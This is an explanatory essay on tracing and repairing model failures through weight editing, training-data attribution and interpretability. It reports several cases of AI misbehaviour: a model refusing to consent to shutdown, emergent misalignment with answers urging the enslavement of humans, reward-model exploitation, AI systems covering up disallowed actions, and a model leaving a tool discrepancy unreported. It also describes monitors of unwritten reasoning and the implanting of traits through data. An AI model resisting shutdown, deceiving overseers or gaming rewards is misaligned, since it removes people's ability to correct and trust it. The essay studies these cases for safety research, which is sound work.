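A behaviour can be easier to change than a fact if a test score shows whether each attempt has helped. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra edited about 0.016 per cent of the small model's weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Its score on an instruction-following test tripled.

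Most of the edit's improvement came from letting the model finish its answers, and little came from teaching it mathematics. When Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before answering, it tends to repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that the unedited model already scores 41.0 per cent when this reasoning mode is switched off.

Syed also worked out what Astra had changed. In each of two layers, it had edited the weights through which 64 neurons add to the hidden state:

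W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Here u is a list of numbers that defines one direction in the hidden state. The formula multiplies the 64 neurons' contribution along that direction by −5 and leaves the rest of their contribution unchanged. Like ROME's edit, it is a rank-one change. The neurons contribute 40 to 56 per cent more along u when the model is looping than when it finishes, so Astra had found something connected with the problem.

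But other edits also stop the loops. Syed fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, on correct answers the model had written itself. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised the score from 15.4 to 39.0 per cent. Training 1,398 weights chosen by gradient raised it to 42.9 per cent, but training the same number at random positions raised it only to 16.3 per cent. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random positions worked as well as chosen ones, which suggests that, as with ROME, an edit can succeed even if its location matters little.

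Syed's edits work differently from Astra's. Their core is in the first three layers, and it adds nearly the same numbers to the hidden state whatever the input. Adding those numbers to the unedited model's hidden state produced about the same accuracy as the edits. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent in Syed's tests and his own best edit scored 46.7. With 4,096 tokens, his edit of 1,398 weights scored 39.5 and Astra's only 6.7. Astra's edit combined with one of Syed's at half strength scored 62.2 per cent at the longer limit, so neither edit was the only correct repair.

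The side effects are uncertain. With reasoning off, the largest of Syed's edits lowered the score on a programming test from 34.1 to 29.3 per cent, and Astra's lowered the mathematics score from 41.0 to 37.2. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the programming test has only 164 problems, so a small loss of ability could easily go unnoticed.

Even smaller edits can have large effects. In *Self-WSP* (2026), language models proposed changes to their own weights. Changing 16 numbers, which control how quickly parts of one layer forget earlier text, raised a MATH-500 score from 7.0 to 24.2 per cent. One proposed edit helped and was kept, although the model's explanation did not match it. According to the explanation, the edit undid a scaling by a certain number, but it actually used that same number again.

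This makes it hard to judge how much understanding a successful edit reflects. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which repeats the mathematics task with Claude, the editing model can save any number of versions, and a tool compares their accuracy with the original's. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that some experiments in Takehi and colleagues' post cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Behaviours without an obvious score are a harder test. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, the model in Takehi and colleagues' experiments could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns as they ran.

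## Can a wrong output be traced to the training data?

Training sets a network's weights from examples, so a developer who can't find a defect in the weights can look for its source in the examples. Suppose 40 mislabelled photographs caused her classifier to label bicycles as "motorbikes". If she could find those photographs, she could correct their labels and retrain the classifier without learning which weights were at fault. Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given output.

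### The ideal question

A training example can be defined as a cause of a wrong output if removing the example and retraining the network would change that output. A developer could test this directly, but only for a few examples. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs. Even if each retraining took one minute, testing every photograph in turn would take more than two years.

Removing one example at a time can also miss a cause. If a training set contains two copies of a mislabelled photograph and either is enough to produce the failure, the failure remains when only one is removed, so neither seems to matter. Testing every combination of examples would solve this, but n examples have 2ⁿ combinations. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson* that testing them all is infeasible for even tiny datasets.

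### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one example were removed from its training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this technique from statistics to neural networks. The technique calculates how the model would respond if the example counted slightly less in training, then assumes that removing it entirely would have a proportionally larger effect.

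The derivation is easiest for a model with a single number, θ. Training picks the θ with the lowest average loss over n examples.

1. Give one example, z, a little extra importance, ε. Training now minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z.
2. At the new minimum, the slope of this sum is zero.
3. At the old minimum, the slope of the average loss was zero. Moving θ by a small amount Δ changes that slope by about HΔ, where H is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.
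4. Therefore HΔ + εg ≈ 0, where g is the slope of the loss on z at the old minimum. This gives Δ ≈ −εg/H.
5. Each example has an importance of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The result is Δ ≈ g/(nH).

Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is its squared distance from θ. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 4. For the example 10, g = 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The curvature H is 2 and n is 4, so Δ ≈ −12/8 = −1.5. The approximation therefore predicts that removing 10 would lower θ to 2.5, but the true value is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

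The error arises because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples, although removing 10 also removes a quarter of that curvature. With the remaining curvature of 1.5, the formula gives the correct change of −2. For a mean, the predicted change is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, or 99.9 per cent with 1,000 numbers.

In a network, θ and g become lists with one entry per weight, and H becomes a table of how each slope responds to each weight, called the Hessian. To estimate the effect on a failure, Koh and Liang also use the slopes of the loss on the failing input:

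change in the loss on the failing input ≈ (1/n) × (slopes for the failing input)ᵀ H⁻¹ (slopes for z)

If the loss measures the distance from the right output, the training examples suspected of causing the error are those whose removal would lower the loss. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example using the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. For a network with 23 million weights, H would have about 529 trillion entries, so practical methods only approximate it.

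Koh and Liang demonstrated the method on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal this influence, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child. But the model was a logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum.

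### Where the approximation fails

Deep networks usually violate the assumptions behind the formula. Many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, so retraining on the same data from new random weights can produce a very different network. Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or because more training would make the network worse on new inputs. Some of the difference after retraining may then come from the extra training. The loss may also curve so sharply that a straight-line estimate is wrong even for a modest change.

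Early results varied widely. On a network with about 2,600 weights, Koh and Liang's estimates for the 100 most influential examples had a correlation of 0.86 with the real effects of removing those examples (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reported a correlation of 0.97 on a very small network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the correlation fell to 0.508. For a large network trained on ImageNet, it was below 0.15.

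The real effect of removing a photograph was hard to measure too. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network a little longer on all 1.2 million training photographs, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single training photograph.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Most of the gap came from starting at the trained weights instead of random ones, adding a term that keeps the new weights close to the old, and stopping training early. Using a linear estimate and handling the Hessian approximately contributed much less.

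One study concluded that influence functions estimate how a network would change if one training example lost its importance while the weights and all other predictions stayed as close as possible to their current values. On five networks for handwritten digits, the estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this change, but −0.55 to 0.45 with the effect of retraining from scratch. The estimates may be good enough for listing possibly mislabelled photographs, but they don't establish that retraining without those photographs would remove the failure.

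### Tracing a language model's answers

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the technique to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with smaller tables for each layer. They tested how well it answered Bae and colleagues' local question instead of retraining the models, which would have cost too much.

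In one answer they traced, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing" in an article about coalition politics. In the largest model, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay.

Even if the scene with Hal did contribute to the answer, deleting it would probably have changed little. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 per cent of the passages examined accounted for only 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the answers whose influence distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage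 reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1.

They also found that a passage had almost no influence if it mentioned the answer before the subject. For a question about whom Grete Stern married, a search for influential passages might therefore miss a text that names Coppola before Stern. The study covered only pretraining, so it can't explain why a fine-tuned assistant gives one answer rather than another.

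### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually use the linear datamodelling score to measure how accurately a method traces outputs to the training data. They retrain the network many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the data, and record the loss on a test input. The score is the rank correlation between these losses and the losses the method predicted.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to a perfect score by not assuming that training reached a minimum. The method works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final loss changes with the importance given to each example. It keeps the random starting weights and the order of the examples fixed, so it predicts how this network would have turned out with different data. With 1 per cent of the data removed, it scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where earlier methods reached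 about 0.25. It scored 0.97 on a language model with 2 billion weights, where earlier methods did no better than guessing.

Quirke and colleagues later compared four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times and measured the loss on 50 test passages:

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few stages of training, approximately | 0.387 |
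| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed slopes | 0.184 |

Other methods have the same difficulty. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 on a tiny language model, after a wide search for good settings.

MAGIC is accurate, but tracing one output takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. This is practical for a short fine-tuning run but hardly for pretraining a large model. MAGIC also needs a record of the training, which developers don't have if they download only someone else's final weights. Its predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because they still rely on a straight-line estimate.

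The score concerns random removals, whereas a developer would remove the examples that seem most responsible for the wrong output. Quirke and colleagues tested this kind of removal after fine-tuning a model on texts that improve its knowledge of biosecurity. Removing the 10 per cent of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. Tracing can therefore find influential data in fine-tuning.

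### When reading the data is not enough

A developer may be able to skip these calculations and find the cause of a failure by reading the training data, if the data resembles the failure. Two findings from 2025 show that training data can also cause failures it does not resemble.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. Someone who read the training data would have expected bad code, but probably not hostile answers to unrelated questions.

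Fine-tuning did not cause this change when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough. A later study by OpenAI researchers supported one explanation, which is that the original examples strengthen a malicious character the model learned in pretraining. Under this explanation, the model then answers other questions as that character too. Helping with a security class is not malicious, so the security-class examples would not strengthen the character.

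Tracing wrong outputs to training data has had some success. In an experiment described by Quirke and colleagues, Jaburi and colleagues had a language model rate how misaligned each answer in a set was, then traced those ratings to the training data. Removing the data they identified reduced misalignment as much as, and sometimes more than, removing the examples flagged by WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text.

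In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student sometimes acquired the preference, although the data never mentioned an animal. With owls, the share of answers naming the owl as the student's favourite animal rose from 12 to about 60 per cent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of a student that learned to love cats.

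Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same model or closely matched ones. This suggests that the lists contain traces of the teacher's particular weights rather than a signal that would affect any model. The LoRA paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It studies models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect.

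If thousands of lists each contribute a little to a model's preference for owls, no small group of them accounts for it. A developer would probably have to replace the whole dataset, and would first have to suspect that the dataset was the cause. When ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, developers at least had a word to search for.

### How often the suspects are guilty

Data tracing gives a developer a ranked list of training documents that may have caused an output, so she needs to know how many of the top ones are right. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured this by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each fact. A method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time when one document taught each fact, but when 50 did, fewer than 10 per cent of its top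 50 were right. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. BM25, a word search that ignores the model, did well throughout, though the invented facts contained distinctive words that made searching easy.

Part of the trouble comes from the loss. If a model gives the next word of a training document a probability p, the usual loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with another loss, −log(p/(1 − p)), and show that

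slope of the usual loss = (1 − p) × slope of the other loss

When p is 0.99, the usual slope is a hundredth of the other one. The words the model has learned best therefore count least, even if they state the fact in question. Standard methods also average over all the words in a document, most of which are irrelevant. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Changing the loss also helped on an older benchmark that checks the results by retraining.

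In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining, although with small GPT-2-type models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then traced only the cases that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. In the tests of one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it, but for another pattern the best figure was 30 per cent. For facts, the best figures were 35 per cent with one collection of texts and 26 per cent with Wikipedia.

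Some of the remaining suspect sentences were relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may well have helped the model. For facts, most of the top-ranked sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for instance Paris but not France. The rankings also compared each training sentence's influence on a right sentence with its influence on a wrong one, so a developer can produce them only if she knows the right output.

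In *Concept Influence* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues propose tracing a behaviour, instead of a single output, to the training data. They report that this finds the data behind a trait more directly than the usual method, which tends to return examples on the same general subject.

For a wrong fact, a developer might expect about three of the top ten sentences to be direct evidence for it. Reading ten sentences and adding to the list with a word search takes little effort. Testing whether those sentences caused the error takes much more, because she has to delete or correct them, retrain the model, and check for regressions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which compares deleting, emphasising and rewriting influential examples, notes that influence estimates can be a poor guide to how such changes affect a language model.

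Even a complete list of the sentences that state a fact may not be enough to remove it from a model. The model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on Wikipedia gave correct answers for about 660 of the facts that the text supported. They then removed the sentences linking the two halves of each fact and trained a new model, which still gave correct answers for roughly 400 of them. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the model may have inferred other answers from related facts, as with unlearning.

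## Does looking inside a network show what to change?

A developer who can't find the source of a failure in the training data can look for it in the network's computation. Each input passes through the same weights and produces its own activations, which are the numbers that the neurons output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its answer from those numbers.

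In an influential early paper, researchers at Anthropic compared this to recovering readable source code from a program that exists only as machine instructions. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that they hoped this work would explain known safety problems and help anticipate new ones. If the comparison held, the developer of the bicycle classifier could read the computation behind "motorbike" much as a programmer reads next_date, and find the step that goes wrong. But she would need parts of the network that each have a meaning, as the variables "month" and "day" do.

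### Neurons with more than one job

Neurons are the obvious parts to examine. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. Early studies found some neurons that matched a recognisable concept, but also polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If such a neuron contributed to a mistake about a car, weakening it might also make the network worse at recognising cats.

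According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network needs to represent more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a bicycle) than it has neurons. The network therefore represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron outputs, and these directions overlap. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that the overlap causes little interference if each feature is rarely active.

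Suppose that a layer has two neurons, whose outputs can be negative, and must represent three features:

- bicycle: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dusk: (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two outputs by that feature's corresponding number, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. A photograph with only a bicycle produces the outputs (1, 0). The bicycle reading is 1, and the other two sums are −0.5, so their readings are zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one is present.

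A bicycle at dusk produces (0.5, −0.87), the sum of the two directions, so the readings for "bicycle" and "dusk" are both 0.5. If the later layer needs a reading of at least 0.6 to answer "bicycle", it will fail on bicycles at dusk, although it handles each correctly on its own. If the picture also contains a dog, the three directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

The developer can't repair this defect by silencing a neuron. Without the first neuron, the network can't detect bicycles at all. Without the second, the bicycle reading at dusk stays at 0.5, and the network can no longer tell dogs from dusk.

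### Sparse autoencoders

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers should study directions instead of neurons, but they first have to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and rewrites each list of activations, h, as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

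The d's are the directions, and the f's, which can't be negative, are their strengths. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of h, the second penalises using many directions at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. In the example, an ideal sparse autoencoder would learn the three directions and rewrite (0.5, −0.87) as one part bicycle and one part dusk.

Someone then has to label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. This is a serious weakness for developers, who often look inside the network after an unusual input has caused a failure.

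In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse autoencoders on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and reported negative results. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations with weights learned from labelled examples, worked better and needs no dictionary. The result shows that a dictionary is a poor way to find something the developer can already name. Because a probe finds only what someone has already thought to label, the comparison didn't test the main attraction of a dictionary, which is that it might contain features nobody was looking for.

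### Two research teams change direction

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries to solve them directly and measures whether its methods help. Nanda and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while the model runs. It doesn't change the weights or require researchers to understand how the model recognises a test.

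Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misbehaviour they do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

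Lindsey gives practical reasons for translating a model's activations into text. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, whereas a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

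Monitoring and root-cause analysis require less understanding than repair does. A monitor needs only a signal that accompanies the bad behaviour, and investigators can stop when they find a faulty reward or a batch of bad training data. Editing the weights directly still requires an account of the mechanism, which both teams have made less of a priority.

### Translating activations into English

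The translation method that Anthropic published in May 2026 is called a natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses activations into something readable and tries to rebuild them, but the readable form is ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

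1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activations at one token, typically about two thirds of the way through its layers.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives these activations in place of a word and writes a description of them.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close copy, while gradient descent makes the reconstructor more accurate.

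The measure of success is

1 − (average squared error of the copy) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the texts, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

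A description can score well without being true or even readable. In early experiments without the Claude summaries, some verbalisers wrote garbled text while the score went up. To check whether later versions used a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

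But the descriptions often contain false details. For a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the text. The researchers found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. They could test only claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what a model "believed".

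### Russian answers to English questions

The method helped diagnose an unwanted behaviour before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a prompt that mentioned vodka got an answer in Russian, apparently because the model had inferred from slight cues that Russian was the user's first language. The word "vodka" was probably not the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

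Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning prompts had mistakenly been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to predict a user's native language from English text. The researchers then searched the training data and found such examples.

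This is a good diagnosis, and the obvious remedy is to correct or remove those examples and train again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, even states that the data caused the behaviour. But neither account describes a comparison between models trained with and without the faulty examples, or reports whether correcting them ended the problem.

It is also hard to tell how much the descriptions contributed. The symptom was a foreign-language answer to an English prompt, so a developer could have searched the fine-tuning data for such pairs without looking inside the model. The descriptions made one explanation more plausible than others, such as a fault in the code that selects each word. They did not identify any weights to change, but the developers had the data, so they didn't need to know which weights were responsible.

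A second case from the same audit comes closer to explaining how the model produced a single output. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a programming tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which shows which internal features contributed most to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" had indeed outweighed one for "ends in 92".

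Even this explanation doesn't show what to change. If a developer weakened the first feature, the model might repeat the tool's wrong answer, but she wants it to give the right answer and report that the tool disagreed. The graph shows how the model chose between two numbers, but not why it didn't mention the conflict.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a defect with a known cause. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed its reward system would score highly, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the single motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic, agents with natural language autoencoders found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Agents with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, found it less than 3 per cent of the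 time. The sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the shared motive.

Even with this improvement, the best agents still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. When agents could search the pretraining data, they often found the planted documents almost at once by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage. This supports reading activations mainly when the data is missing or too large to search. Computation is another limit. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

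### Are neurons readable after all?

In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenges the reason for using autoencoders. He helped to establish the idea that neurons are tangled, but he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. The neuron for cats and cars, for example, was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

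He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first detects one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. If he is right, a researcher can trace how the combination arose, whereas superposition would make it largely arbitrary.

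To measure how common readable neurons are, Cammarata audited the language model Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, calling each side a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. An automated study he had started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

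Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, because it depends on how closely related two things must be to count as one job and on whether weak activations count. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to text about other voyages or steam engines. If only strong activations count, his estimate rises to about 97 per cent, though that figure comes from small samples.

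His results on the image network InceptionV1 suggest that a network's readability also depends on its design. In the original version, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with later improvements to its structure, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Other researchers had developed these improvements to help deep networks learn, not to make them readable. A developer might therefore be able to make future networks easier to interpret with few drawbacks, although this doesn't help with one she has already trained.

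A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more careful measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

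Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "ships and shipwrecks" rules out most of it. In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token from the description alone. Replacing the neuron with this simulation undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and their descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active.

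testingthewaters replies that the difficulty of interpretability depends on the dataset. Researchers want to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it there. Others are more dismissive. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's post amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01 per cent.

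Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right. Cammarata estimates the share of neurons whose function someone could name, while Hilton estimates how much researchers can explain of the way the model works, including how its neurons combine to produce an answer. For instance, a developer could describe when each of the three neurons in Bollig's small network is active without noticing that the network fails for the inputs 100 and 0, because that failure comes from how the neurons combine.

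### How many neurons a developer would have to read

The number of neurons involved in each output is another obstacle. Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2 per cent comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons per token each model had to keep to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent.

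Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The same happened in all four families of ordinary models, which send every token through all their neurons:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
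|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Mixture-of-experts models can also seem to need fewer neurons than they do. Tigges and colleagues tested a model with one expert that processes every token, and they left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, it found that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, instead of 7.8 per cent. If all the active neurons are selected from a single pool, 12 per cent are enough.

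Even with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, a developer would face about 29 million active neurons in a 100-token answer. She wouldn't need to read all the labels to investigate a specific error, because most of the neurons would have little to do with it. She could look for the ones that raised the score of the wrong word, for example with an attribution graph. Earlier work by the research group Transluce, which inneratom-ai credits, showed that small sets of neurons can faithfully explain particular behaviours. A short explanation of one output may well exist, but finding it takes a method for tracing contributions, which labels alone don't provide.

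### From reading to repair

A developer who finds a readable neuron that contributes to a wrong output still has to know what else the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the neuron's function is clear, weakening it to suppress the first answer could also make the second less likely.

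This seems to be common. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, so they consider neurons easier to read than earlier work had assumed. But a neuron that always contributes the same word can still serve many unrelated facts, so a readable neuron isn't necessarily safe to edit. The developer can at least use the label to decide which regressions to look for, such as testing the model on apostles and kings if the label is "John".

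Knowing what activates a neuron or feature doesn't show what changing it will do, either. *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic researchers, reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. This gives developers another reason to examine where a feature's output goes as well as which inputs activate it.

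Steering experiments show how well a reading can guide a change. After Opus 4.6 read the first line of the couplet about the rabbit, the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the end of the first line. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

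The researchers also made this change at a single token they chose. A repair to the weights would apply to every text, including those in which the rabbit is the right ending. To be safe, the repair would have to change the behaviour only where that behaviour is wrong, which again requires the missing specification.

Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons, chosen by reading what activates them and what they contribute, can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The developer doesn't need to collect labelled examples. They also compared fine-tuned models' neurons with the same models' neurons before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison helps only with defects that arose in fine-tuning, and only if the earlier weights still exist.

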